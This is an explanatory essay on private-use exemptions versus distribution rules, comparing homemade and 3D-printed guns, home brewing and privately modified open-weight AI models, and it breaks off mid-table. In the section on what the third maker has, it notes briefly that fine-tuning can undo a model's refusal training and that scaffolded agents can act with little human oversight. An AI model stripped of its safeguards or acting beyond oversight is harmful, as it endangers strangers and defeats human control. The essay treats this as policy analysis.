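# Private use versus distribution as the legal line for homemade guns, home-made alcohol, private copies and modified AI models

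## Why do laws exempt what people make for their own use?

A private-use exemption frees people from a licence, tax or ban when they make or copy something for themselves and do not sell or share it. United States federal law has such exemptions for homemade guns and home-brewed beer, and copyright law in some countries has them for private copies. Stricter rules usually apply to distribution, which means giving or selling someone else the thing, a copy of it or the instructions for it. People can now also download an AI model, modify it at home and keep the result. Such a model can affect many strangers even if its owner never distributes it, so it is an open question whether the distinction between private use and distribution suits it.

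### Three makers

Suppose three adults in the same American town each make something at home. One buys an unfinished pistol frame (the part that houses the firing mechanism) and completes it, another brews beer, and the third downloads an AI model and trains it further. Each then considers giving the result to a friend.

The gunmaker now has a privately made firearm, or "ghost gun", which is a gun that someone other than a licensed manufacturer has completed, usually without a serial number. Federal law does not require people to number or register a homemade gun if they do not make guns for livelihood or profit, though some states add their own rules, according to *Privately Made Firearms* (2025) from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The friend may have the gun if both live in the same state, unless the maker knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the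 law bars the friend from owning one. A friend in another state must generally collect it from a licensed dealer, according to ATF's *Firearms Questions and Answers* (2026).

The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) administers rules that exempt the brewer's beer from tax up to a yearly limit. The brewer may take the beer out of the house for family use, a tasting or a contest, but TTB's regulation *Removal of Beer* forbids selling it or offering it for sale. The gun law depends on who the friend is and where the friend lives, and the beer law on whether money changes hands, so passing the thing to another person doesn't by itself change how either law applies.

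The law is less settled for the owner of a modified AI model. A downloadable model's licence may restrict what people do with it. Sharing the model with a friend means sending a copy of the file, so the sender still has the model. Even a model kept private may be regulated. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the European Union's AI Act may cover models they never release.

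### What the third maker has

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. It need not be open source, since developers often withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), so individuals don't do it at home, but altering an existing model is far cheaper.

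People usually modify an AI model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples to change how it behaves. A person can fine-tune a model to work in a minority language or to draft legal documents. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Private modification means altering a model, by fine-tuning or otherwise, and keeping the result to oneself.

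Scaffolding is ordinary software around a model that lets it work in a loop, use tools, keep notes and run as many copies, without changing its weights. Simple scaffolding can give a model a calculator. More elaborate scaffolding produces an agent, a system that can create files, act on the web and delegate tasks with little or no human oversight. In one competition, an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

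Open weights are also hard to take back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to stop many casual users. But a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

Unlike home brewers, people who build a gun from a nearly finished frame or fine-tune a finished AI model rely on a supplier who did most of the making. A government can therefore influence them by regulating the supplier instead of what they do at home.

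### Five acts that a law can target

Supplying is one of five acts to which a legislature can attach a licence, a tax or a ban.

| Act | Pistol | Beer | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Completing the frame | Brewing | Fine-tuning the weights |
| Possessing | Keeping the gun | Keeping the bottles | Keeping the altered weights on a disk |
| Using | Carrying or firing it | Drinking it | Running it, with or without scaffolding |
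| Distributing | Giving or selling the gun | Giving or selling the bottles | Sending or posting a copy of the weights |
| Supplying tools or instructions | Selling unfinished frames, drilling guides or design files | Selling kits and recipes | Publishing the original weights, training code or example data |

A tool rule regulates equipment or software instead of the maker. Legislatures also write rules that combine making with distribution. US federal law lets individuals make guns for themselves but requires a licence for anyone ATF considers to be in the business of manufacturing them for sale or distribution, so whether making a gun is legal depends on what the maker intends to do with it. Federal law also forbids anyone without the proper licence to possess a device that turns a pistol into a machine gun, even if that person may legally make an ordinary pistol.

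The line between using and distributing is less clear for AI models. A person can put a modified model behind a web page and let strangers send it requests. The strangers get the model's benefits or harms without anyone receiving a copy of the weights, so a law that covers only the distribution of copies would not apply.

Legislatures often refuse to exempt possession. Dubber's *Policing Possession* (2001) reported that New York law contained at least 153 possession offences, and that one in five prison or jail sentences imposed by the state's courts in 1998 was for one of them. Possession is easy for police to detect and for prosecutors to prove. One of Dubber's examples is Charles Apprendi, who fired several shots into the home of a Black family in an otherwise white neighbourhood and was sentenced on three counts, all for possession.

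Dubber objects that possession offences punish the threat of harm rather than harm itself, and that they treat people as hazards for the state to remove. They can also apply to people who meant no harm. English courts have upheld the conviction of a man for having an illegal gun that he believed to be an antique. The argument for these offences is that it is too late for a government to act once someone has misused a deadly thing. The strength of that argument depends on how deadly the thing is and how many people have it for good reasons. Dubber's objection is much weaker where the prosecution must prove more than possession, such as an intent to hurt someone or a failure to store a dangerous object safely.

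### Five reasons for the exemption

If governments can punish people merely for having something, they need a reason to leave private makers alone. Legal and philosophical writing supplies five:

1. One person's output is small.
2. The risk falls mainly on the maker.
3. Policing homes is costly and intrusive.
4. The government's power may reach only trade or taxation.
5. Making may be a protected liberty.

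Only some of the reasons for these exemptions depend on what is being made. The arguments that people make small amounts and bear the risk themselves may hold for beer but not for something else. A limit on government power or a constitutional right can protect the maker of a dangerous thing just as well as the maker of a harmless one.

The first reason is that people who make things for their own use usually make little. For home brewing, the federal allowance also caps output at 100 gallons a year for a household with one adult and 200 for a household with two or more. This reason is based on the assumption that a person working alone in the evenings can make only a limited amount. The assumption is weaker where a machine does the work or where copying costs nothing.

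It also treats each household separately. A million households with 100 gallons each have 100 million gallons of beer in total. Lawyers call it aggregation when they argue that government may regulate many small private acts because their sum is large. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that each release of an open-weight model may add an acceptable amount of risk, but that these additions may still compound into a large one.

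**The second reason is that the risk falls on the maker.** John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use compulsion against an adult only "to prevent harm to others", and never for the person's own good alone. Philosophers call this the harm principle. It leaves people free in self-regarding conduct, which affects only themselves, or affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. Mill was counting only direct effects, those "in the first instance", since almost anything a person does may eventually affect somebody else. A brewer who drinks a bad batch alone directly affects only himself. If he sells it, the principle no longer protects him, because "trade is a social act" and selling to the public affects other people's interests.

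The harm principle concerns whom an act affects. This differs from the line between private use and distribution, though the two sound similar, because a sale is only one way of affecting people. Mill writes that if people bought poison only to commit murder, it would be right to prohibit both its manufacture and its sale. He rejects a ban because people also want poison for innocent and useful purposes. A homemade pistol is more like poison than like homemade beer, because it can kill a stranger without ever leaving its maker's hands. So a thing can endanger others even when only its maker has it or a copy of it.

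Mill also thought that drunkenness was ordinarily no business of the law, but that someone convicted of violence committed while drunk could rightly be punished just for getting drunk again. Federal gun law similarly distinguishes between people. According to ATF's *Can a non-licensee acquire an unfinished firearm frame or receiver* (2022), people may make a gun for personal use only if the law does not prohibit them from possessing one.

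Mill saw a difficulty in leaving the user free while punishing the supplier. He asked whether the law may close public gambling houses if people may gamble in their own homes. The argument against closing them is that earning a living from a permissible act cannot make it a crime. The argument for closing them is that a supplier who profits has an interest in promoting excess. Mill would not say whether this interest was enough to justify the "moral anomaly" of fining the keeper and not the gambler, although he did think it justified some restrictions on dealers in alcohol. He was firmer that people must be free to advise others to do whatever those others are allowed to do, and had doubts only where the adviser profits. All of this concerns acts whose harm falls on the person who chooses them, so it gives little support for protecting instructions for making something that endangers third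 parties.

**Reason 3, the burden of policing homes.** Mill accepted that the state should sometimes leave a private act alone even when it concerns others, because control would produce "other evils, greater than those which it would prevent". Inspectors can check a commercial brewery's premises and accounts, and the state can revoke its licence, but enforcing a ban on home brewing would require inspecting people's kitchens. Mill was also wary of preventive laws in general, because almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be said to make some crime easier.

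John Stuart Mill wanted sellers of poisons to record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers would barely notice, but a poisoner would find it hard to escape detection. When someone makes a thing at home, there is no sale to record, so only more intrusive controls remain. This is a good explanation of why governments exempt home makers, and of why police have such trouble tracing homemade guns.

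Dubber's evidence that possession is easy to detect only partly undercuts this reason. Two of the leading search cases that Dubber lists, *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) and *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), concern people officers stopped in the street. Finding a gun in a coat is much easier than finding one in a house that the police have no cause to enter.

**The fourth reason is limited government power.** Some exemptions exist because a broader law might have exceeded the powers of the government that wrote it. The US Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, including the powers to tax and to regulate commerce between the states. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), another of the possession cases in Dubber's article, the Supreme Court threw out a federal conviction for having a gun at a school because the statute went beyond the commerce power. State legislatures face no such limit,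 as New York's long list of possession offences suggests. Limits on power can therefore determine which government may act, but not whether any government should.

Whether a law can reasonably exempt private use depends on its purpose as well as its legal basis. If a tax exempts home brewers, the government loses a little revenue from each of them, which it can tolerate. Exempting private makers from a safety rule may do much more harm, because a single dangerous maker can cause most of the damage the rule was meant to prevent.

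**Reason 5, a protected liberty.** Mill held that no society is free without "liberty of tastes and pursuits", which would cover most hobbies as long as they do not harm others. Constitutions protect fewer activities, but more firmly. An American who makes a gun can appeal to the Second Amendment's right to keep and bear arms, and one who writes or alters software can try to invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

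Where no such text applies, courts have protected private conduct less. Capers and Bellin, in the *Yale Law Journal*, discuss early cases in which American judges briefly resisted the idea that a legislature could criminalize drug use or possession. In their account, the Supreme Court later became "an eager drug warrior".

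## When may an American make a gun at home?

In most of the United States, the freedom to make a gun at home rests on a statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, though people who make one can also appeal to the Second Amendment. The Act requires a licence from anyone who engages "in the business of importing, manufacturing, or dealing in firearms". As ATF explained in its 2022 assessment of the gun trade, the Act doesn't regulate people who make guns outside that business, so they need no permission to make an ordinary gun.

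Besides needing no licence, an owner who builds a gun from raw material doesn't have to put a serial number on it or undergo a background check. A licensed manufacturer must number each gun, and a licensed dealer must normally run a background check before selling it. The exemption generally doesn't cover people with felony convictions, but no official sees the gun being made. If police later find it at a crime scene, it has no serial number that ATF could use to trace its maker or buyer.

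Federal law limits how much beer a person can brew at home each year, but not how many guns a person can make. ATF reported that a tabletop milling machine costing about $2,500 could produce a frame every 35 minutes, so the idea that one person's output is small does little to justify exempting home makers from licensing. The exemption depends on the maker's purpose. A person needs no licence to make a cabinet full of pistols for a private collection, but does need one to make far fewer to sell for a living.

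The exemption also covers more or fewer people whenever the rules on ownership change. In August 2026 the Justice Department published a rule to restore gun rights to some people with felony convictions (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). Under federal law, anyone who regains the right to own a gun through that rule can also make one.

### Selling it later

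A person who made a pistol for personal use may later sell it or give it to a friend within the same state. Federal rules don't require a private person who occasionally sells such a gun to mark it first, as the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit noted in *National Association for Gun Rights v. Polis* (2026). The buyer doesn't have to pass a background check unless the state requires one for private sales.

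A maker needs a licence once selling guns becomes a business, but no fixed number of sales determines when that happens. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule on when someone is in business as a gun dealer, which also affected hobbyists who sell occasionally. The government dropped its appeal in *Texas v. ATF*, which challenged the rule, and the judge vacated it in 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Whether a seller needs a licence again depends on the general wording of the statute.

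A homemade gun gets a serial number when it enters the licensed trade, which may happen years after it was made, or never. A dealer who takes one into stock must mark it within seven days or before selling it, whichever comes first. A gunsmith who repairs one and returns it the same day can leave it unmarked, but one who keeps it overnight must record it and add a number.

### Guns outside the exemption

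Congress has not extended the exemption to every weapon.

| Weapon | Federal law for a home maker in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pistol, rifle or shotgun | No licence, approval or serial number needed |
| Gun that security equipment cannot detect | Making it is illegal |
| Machine gun, or a part that converts another gun into one | Possession is illegal, with narrow exceptions |
| Destructive device, such as a grenade | Approval, registration and a $200 tax before making |
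| Silencer, short-barrelled rifle or shotgun, or disguised gun | Approval and registration before making, but the government has stopped enforcing this |

The machine-gun ban applies to possession, so a person who makes a machine gun at home breaks the ban by finishing it, whatever the purpose. Conversion devices, or "switches", count as machine guns even though they can't fire anything by themselves.

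This ban may be vulnerable in court because it applies even to guns with no link to interstate commerce. A gun club and three individuals are challenging Congress's power to pass it, and in November 2026 the Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against sending their case, *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), straight to the full court. The same court has already agreed to reconsider its approach to the federal ban on gun possession by felons, which is the main federal limit on who may make a gun at home.

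### The National Firearms Act and its missing tax

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 to restrict the "gangster weapons" of the Prohibition years. The act covers silencers, machine guns, destructive devices, rifles with barrels under 16 inches and shotguns with barrels under 18 inches (Federal Register, 2026), but not ordinary handguns.

The Act has no private-use exemption. It applies equally to a gun that someone makes at home and one that a shop sends to a customer in another state, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas observed in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* in August 2026. Before making a silencer, a person must send ATF an application with fingerprints, a photograph and a detailed description of the weapon, notify local law enforcement, and wait for approval. ATF's approval also registers the weapon under the maker's name and address, and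 the maker must engrave a serial number on it. Violations can bring up to ten years in prison.

Under the Act, "making" a weapon includes assembling or altering one. Someone who cuts down the barrel of a shop-bought shotgun has therefore made a new weapon, even though a factory built almost all of it. A legislature could define making an AI model just as broadly, to include fine-tuning.

The National Firearms Act could cover guns made at home because Congress wrote it as a tax law. In 1934, Congress doubted that it could regulate guns that never left a state, so it put a $200 tax, roughly $5,000 in today's money, on making or transferring each weapon the Act covered. Congress meant the tax to be prohibitive. For nearly 90 years, courts accepted the Act's applications and registry as ways of collecting it.

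In July 2025 Congress passed a law cutting the tax to $0 from January 2026 for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a group of concealable weapons that includes pen guns and umbrella guns. It left the paperwork in place. A coalition of gun owners, companies, associations and 15 states sued. Judge James Wesley Hendrix ruled for them on 5 August 2026, reasoning that the taxing power can't support rules for these weapons once the rules no longer raise revenue. He said the government couldn't rely on the power to regulate interstate commerce either, because Congress had not invoked that power when it wrote the provisions.

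The ruling is about which power Congress used. Hendrix did not decide whether the Second Amendment protects silencers or the people who make them, and said that Congress would have to make any fix. Congress could presumably bring back the tax, or try to pass the same requirements under the commerce power. Litigation over home distilling also involves the taxing power.

Hendrix's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers from enforcement of the provisions, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that federal courts can't issue orders protecting everyone. Texas was a plaintiff, but the order covered the state's agencies and not people who merely lived there, as Freeman Law pointed out in *Why Form 4 Still Applies After the Texas NFA Injunction*. A Texan who belonged to Gun Owners of America, one of the plaintiffs, could therefore make a silencer without approval,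 while a neighbour who belonged to no such group still needed it.

In practice this limit lasted about two months. On 9 October the Justice Department announced that it would stop enforcing the registration requirements more broadly, as Richer (2026) reported in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*. The department had also chosen not to appeal. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told Richer that a nationwide policy would avoid a confusing patchwork of rules. According to ATF (2026), the policy covers both making and transferring the untaxed weapons, but machine guns and destructive devices remain subject to the full Act.

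Most people who make silencers at home therefore rely on a government policy rather than a court order. The requirements and penalties are still in the statute, and a later administration could enforce them again. State laws on these weapons still apply.

Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"*, predicted that the change would lead more people to make untraceable silencers and short guns that fit under a coat. Lickenbrock writes for a site run by the gun-control campaign group Everytown and published this less than two weeks after the change, before there were figures to test it. The prediction is still plausible, because anyone who was willing to make a silencer but not to be fingerprinted for it now has less reason not to make one.

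### Kits and the people who sell them

Most homemade guns that reach the market begin as nearly finished products. In the 1980s and 1990s, people making guns at home usually had to bend a frame out of sheet metal, using presses and welding equipment that few people owned. ATF describes such guns as relatively rare. In 2009, sellers on the West Coast began marketing large numbers of "80% receivers", which are unfinished rifle frames. The percentage was a sales term with no legal meaning. Other companies later sold whole pistol kits, which typically included an unfinished frame, the other parts, drill bits, a plastic drilling guide and instructions.

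Most of these sellers held that the Gun Control Act didn't apply to them because an unfinished frame wasn't yet a frame. They added no serial numbers, ran no background checks and kept no sales records. The buyer then finished the gun under the private-use exemption, so a company and its customer could together produce a working pistol without any of the checks that apply to one sold in a shop. The exemption therefore protected commercial suppliers as well as hobbyists.

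ATF responded in 2022 with a rule aimed at sellers. A company that sells kits from which a buyer can readily make a gun must have a licence, put a serial number on the frame and run a background check. The buyer still needs no licence to finish the gun at home, but the gun now has a serial number and a dealer has a record of who bought it.

Gun owners and kit makers challenged the rule, arguing that ATF had extended the 1968 Act to things that were not firearms. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected the challenge, holding that the Act allows ATF to regulate at least some kits. The Court ruled only on the meaning of the statute. As the Tenth Circuit later noted, the justices did not address whether regulating kits is constitutional.

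A rule on sellers misses private individuals who pass unmarked kits to others and people who don't need a kit. After ATF proposed the rule in 2021, one manufacturer began marketing a home milling machine that could cut a complete rifle receiver from a plain block of aluminium. The company's earlier machines had finished receivers that were already mostly made. Home 3D printers also let people avoid kits.

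### What the recovery figures measure

ATF's main evidence that homemade guns reach criminals is the number that police recover. Police reported 1,758 suspected privately made firearms to ATF for tracing in 2016 and 19,344 in 2021. A later ATF series shows about 1,600 in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. Some of it probably occurred because ATF was teaching officers to recognise and report these guns during the same years. ATF also thinks the figures are too low, because a homemade gun can carry a fake serial number or a factory-made part with a company's name on it, and police may mistake it for a commercial gun. Totals for past years can also differ between reports. ATF's 2022 report put the 2017 total at 2,552, more than 50% higher than the figure in the later series.

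The figures are also little help in judging how dangerous the average homemade gun is. Police recovered about 45,240 suspected homemade guns from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021, and ATF linked 692 of them, or about 1.5%, to homicides or attempted homicides. To compare homemade guns with commercial ones, a researcher would need to know how many homemade guns people have made. Missing paperwork makes the guns hard to count as well as trace, and ATF says the total is nearly impossible to find out.

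The counts don't show who made each gun, which is the largest gap in the evidence on the exemption. Some makers built a pistol and then used it in a crime. Others built pistols to sell, which was already illegal without a licence. Ending the exemption would create a new offence for the first group, but for the illegal sellers it would mainly make an existing offence easier to prove. The high figure for 2023 doesn't show that the kit rule failed, because kits sold before the rule took effect in August 2022 were still in people's homes.

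### Colorado narrows the exemption

Some state legislatures have gone further than ATF. As of April 2022, ATF counted at least 11 states, plus the District of Columbia, that regulated some aspect of homemade guns. California, Connecticut, New Jersey and New York required makers to mark and register their guns. Hawaii and New Jersey banned making guns without a licence.

Colorado's law, which passed in 2023 and took effect in January 2024, forbids people to possess, buy, sell, transfer or transport guns, frames or parts kits that have no serial number. It also forbids anyone except a federally licensed manufacturer to make a frame or receiver, "including through the use of a three-dimensional printer". A first offence is a misdemeanour and a second is a felony. Federal law allows a person to keep an unmarked homemade pistol as long as they break no other law with it, but Colorado makes possession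 alone a crime.

Three gun owners and two gun-rights associations sued. The owners had all bought or owned kits from Polymer80, then a leading kit company, and wanted to keep buying kits and building pistols from them. They argued that the manufacturing ban made this illegal even if the kit had a serial number. The state replied that the ban was narrower than they claimed. It compared finishing a kit to assembling a model aeroplane, which people don't ordinarily call manufacturing the aeroplane.

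The Tenth Circuit agreed with the state in April 2026. Some dictionary definitions of "manufacture" would include finishing a kit, while others suggest working from raw material, so the court relied on the wording of the rest of the statute. Colorado's legislature had defined an unfinished frame as an article that has "reached a stage in manufacture" at which someone can readily complete, assemble or convert it. The court concluded that the legislature had changed verbs deliberately, so the company manufactures the unfinished frame and the customer completes it. The statute's only example of manufacturing, 3D printing, also starts from raw material.

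Two people in Colorado can therefore make identical pistols at home and only one of them breaks the law. A person who buys a serialised kit, passes the background check and finishes the frame acts legally. A person who prints or mills the frame from raw material needs a federal manufacturer's licence. Although the second person is no more dangerous for having done more of the work, the distinction makes sense if the aim is to have every maker pass a background check, because a kit seller can run one and someone selling a block of aluminium cannot.

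This reading also meant that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the manufacturing ban. They had no access to 3D printers and wanted only to finish kits, so the ban didn't apply to them. The court did not decide whether Colorado may ban people from making frames from raw material.

The appeals court did revive the rest of the case. The trial judge had treated the possession ban as a condition on the commercial sale of guns, a type of law the Supreme Court has presumed constitutional. The appeals court rejected this because the ban would also apply to someone given an unmarked kit by a friend. It also allowed the plaintiffs to challenge the ban on buying unmarked kits, because Colorado's law, unlike federal rules, covers sales between private individuals. Judge Paul Kelly dissented on that point. The plaintiffs had bought only from a company, and one had testified that a homemade gun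 was never meant for resale or even as a gift.

### Does the Second Amendment protect making?

The Second Amendment protects a right to "keep and bear" arms and doesn't mention making them. Under the Supreme Court's test in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), if the Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The government doesn't have to show this for a restriction on making guns if the text doesn't cover making them.

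In *Rigby v. Jennings* (2022), a federal judge temporarily blocked Delaware's bans on making and possessing untraceable guns. The judge reasoned that a right to keep arms would mean little if nobody could make them, and found that Delaware had not pointed to a historical tradition of similar laws. A month later, in *Defense Distributed v. Bonta* (2022), a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion in a case about milling machines, reasoning that the Second Amendment's text does not mention people making their own guns. Neither decision binds courts in other states.

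The argument in *Rigby* supports a right to make guns more clearly than a right to make them at home. People can't keep guns unless someone makes them, but factories could do that. Gun owners can answer that a right which depends on licensed companies is only as strong as the government's willingness to license them. They also have some historical support, since ATF itself accepts that Americans were making their own guns long before the 1968 Act and that many hobbyists continued afterwards.

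Even if the Amendment protects home making, it may not protect making a gun in secret. Colorado's rules for kits should be easier to defend than Delaware's bans, because a lawful maker who adds a serial number and passes a background check still ends up with the same pistol, while a complete ban would prevent home making altogether. Colorado's ban on working from raw material is harder to defend, because it excludes even people willing to engrave a number and submit to a check. The Colorado case has gone back to the trial judge, but only on possessing and acquiring unmarked guns and kits. A ruling on the manufacturing ban will have to wait for a plaintiff who wants to make a frame from raw material.

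## What happens to the exemption when the gun is a computer file?

A home 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. Once a skilled person has worked out how to make a gun part and posted the design, anyone with a suitable printer can download the file and repeat much of the work without that skill. When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, people who made guns at home had to do the skilled work themselves. Now thousands of people can use one person's design, and the federal exemption still treats each of them as someone making a gun for private use.

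3D printers have also become common. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, reports an industry estimate that the number worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some now cost a few hundred dollars. People use the printers to make toys, artificial limbs and aeroplane parts as well as gun parts.

It is unclear how many guns people have printed. The federal count of suspected homemade guns that police recover doesn't separate printed guns from guns built from kits. Everytown's *Leading the way California legislature passes groundbreaking legislation* mentions one case, the seizure of 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns from an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose.

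A legislature that wants to limit printed guns can regulate the printing, the file or the printer. New Jersey started with the first two.

### New Jersey's two bans

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes design files for guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator and parts of the AR-15 rifle. The company's lawyers say people have downloaded the files millions of times (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. The company took them off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead.

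That November New Jersey's legislature made it a crime to use a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component without a manufacturer's licence. It also made it a crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in the state a digital model that "may be used to program" a printer to make any of these.

The first crime has no exemption for people who print guns for private use. The second covers much more than trade, because the statute defines distributing to include giving, lending, sharing and displaying, "whether for pecuniary gain or not". A hobbyist who emails a design to an unlicensed friend in New Jersey commits the same offence as a company that sells it. Neither provision makes it a crime to keep a design file.

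Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020, with a screening system that excludes people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. It and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, challenged both provisions. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of their suit.

The challengers lost on the printing ban because they had no standing. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, noted that the complaint didn't mention anyone who had tried to print a gun and been unable to. Barring a company from sending files to other people doesn't stop it from making a gun itself. Two months later, the Tenth Circuit declined to rule on Colorado's manufacturing ban for a similar reason. Two federal appeals courts have now heard challenges to bans on home printing this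 year without deciding whether such a ban is constitutional.

The challengers also argued that the ban on sharing was too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause disagreed, because the statute's test is whether a file can program a printer to make a gun or a part, not what a particular reader could do with it. A jury can decide whether a file meets that test as a question of fact.

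### Is a gun file speech?

The main dispute was about the First Amendment. A court first asks whether the Amendment covers an activity. If it does, the government has to justify restricting it, and sometimes it can. Defense Distributed argued that the Amendment covers all computer code.

Three other appeals courts had considered the question about 25 years earlier. In *Bernstein* (1999) and *Junger* (2000), professors who wanted to publish encryption code challenged federal export rules. Both courts agreed that the professors' code was speech, although the *Bernstein* decision was later withdrawn. *Junger* went further, holding that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people can read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *Corley* (2001) concerned copyright law's ban on distributing tools that unlock DVDs. The court held that code can be speech when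 it conveys information to other programmers, but it upheld the ban because the ban applied to the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc.

Krause rejected the view that code is automatically speech. *Junger* had compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. Krause answered that playing and composing music are always expressive, while some code only makes a machine act. The First Amendment doesn't protect an act just because someone could learn from it. Robbing a bank could teach people how to rob banks, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. Krause also mentioned aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products, and said that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

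Under the Third Circuit's test, a court considers:

- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

The judges never applied this test to the gun files, because the complaint didn't describe the files in enough detail. It listed file formats without explaining which files were ready for a printer, which ones New Jersey restricted or what ideas they conveyed. Some were plain-text documents about federal gun law, which the statute doesn't cover. The complaint said every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but Krause considered this a bare assertion. The trial judge had invited the challengers to add details, but they chose not to.

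The ruling is therefore narrower than some of its supporters suggest. The court held that these challengers had not supplied the facts it needed to assess whether the First Amendment barred the regulation. Another publisher with a more detailed complaint about similar files could still win. Everytown Law, whose lawyers backed New Jersey in the case, overstates the ruling in the title of *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution*.

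In August 2026 the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered too early what the code does. In their view, the First Amendment covers any code that communicates, and what the code can do matters only when the government defends its law. They say the files "do not self-execute", since making a gun also takes software, hardware, materials and human judgement. They also warn that the Third Circuit's test is spreading. A federal judge in Florida adopted it about two weeks after the ruling.

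The order of the questions determines who has to produce evidence first. New Jersey would have to explain why it needs its law under *Junger*, whereas under the Third Circuit's test the publisher first has to explain what its files communicate. Even if the Supreme Court prefers *Junger*, the publisher may still be unable to publish in New Jersey, since the court in *Corley* treated the DVD program as speech and still upheld the ban.

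The justices could also take the case without addressing code. It began in Texas, and the petition's other question is whether the New Jersey court should have sent it back when the Fifth Circuit said it belonged there. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September and the state filed one on 25 November. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

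### Colorado bans printing but not sharing

A bill introduced in Colorado's legislature in early 2026 was even broader than New Jersey's law. It would have banned printing guns, distributing the files, and possessing the files in circumstances that showed an intent to distribute them or to make a gun illegally. The House-passed version of *House Bill 26-1144* (2026) dropped the ban on possessing the files and reduced distribution to a civil infraction.

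The Senate then removed the distribution ban as well, because Governor Jared Polis had said he wouldn't sign a bill that included it, according to the Steamboat Pilot's *To avoid governor's veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision* (2026). His office didn't explain his objection. Critics had argued that the ban would limit access to information and infringe the First Amendment. Tom Sullivan, one of the bill's sponsors, has signalled that he will try again in 2027, after Polis leaves office.

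The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1144*, in force since 1 July 2026, covers only making. It forbids using a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine to produce a gun, an unfinished frame or receiver, a large-capacity magazine or a rapid-fire device. Licensed manufacturers, accredited gunsmithing courses and props are exempt. A first offence is a misdemeanour and a second is a felony.

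This reverses the usual private-use exemption. Under the act, a person in Colorado can post a gun file for anyone to download but can't print the gun at home for personal use. A legislature might choose this to avoid a fight over free speech, since the law doesn't restrict who may read or share a design. But to enforce it, police have to find out what people do indoors.

A 2023 Colorado law made it a crime for unlicensed people to 3D-print a gun's frame or receiver. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1144* (2026) found one conviction for this in the three fiscal years ending in mid-2025, although the law was in force for only about half of that time. The low number could mean that few people in Colorado print guns or that the police rarely catch those who do.

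Under the New York State Legislature's budget act, *S. 9005--C* (2026), making a ghost gun, including by printing it, is a felony. Giving a gun file to someone who lacks both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence is a misdemeanour, unless the sender reasonably believes that the recipient won't use it to break the rules on gun files. Possessing a file is a misdemeanour only if the person intends to make an illegal weapon or distribute the file unlawfully.

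Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, worries that the sharing offence could affect journalists and researchers who study these guns. The exception for reasonable belief should protect many of them. New Jersey's sharing offence has no such exception, so it covers sending a file to an unlicensed historian as well as to a would-be gunmaker.

### Rules for the printer

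New York and California have also passed laws that regulate the printers themselves. Both laws require a printer to hold every job, even a toy or a door handle, until software has checked the design and determined that it isn't for a gun. New York's law also covers certain gun parts, and its definition of a printer includes machines that cut an object out of a block of material.

The software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) lets the state build such a library, including scans of guns police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. One method compares shapes and dimensions and rejects designs that closely match a gun part. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor whom Lieb quotes, likens the idea to a phone app that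 identifies a tree from a photograph.

Neither sales ban has started, and both depend on someone first working out a standard for the software.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the standard | A working group of experts convened by the state | ASTM International, a private standards organisation |
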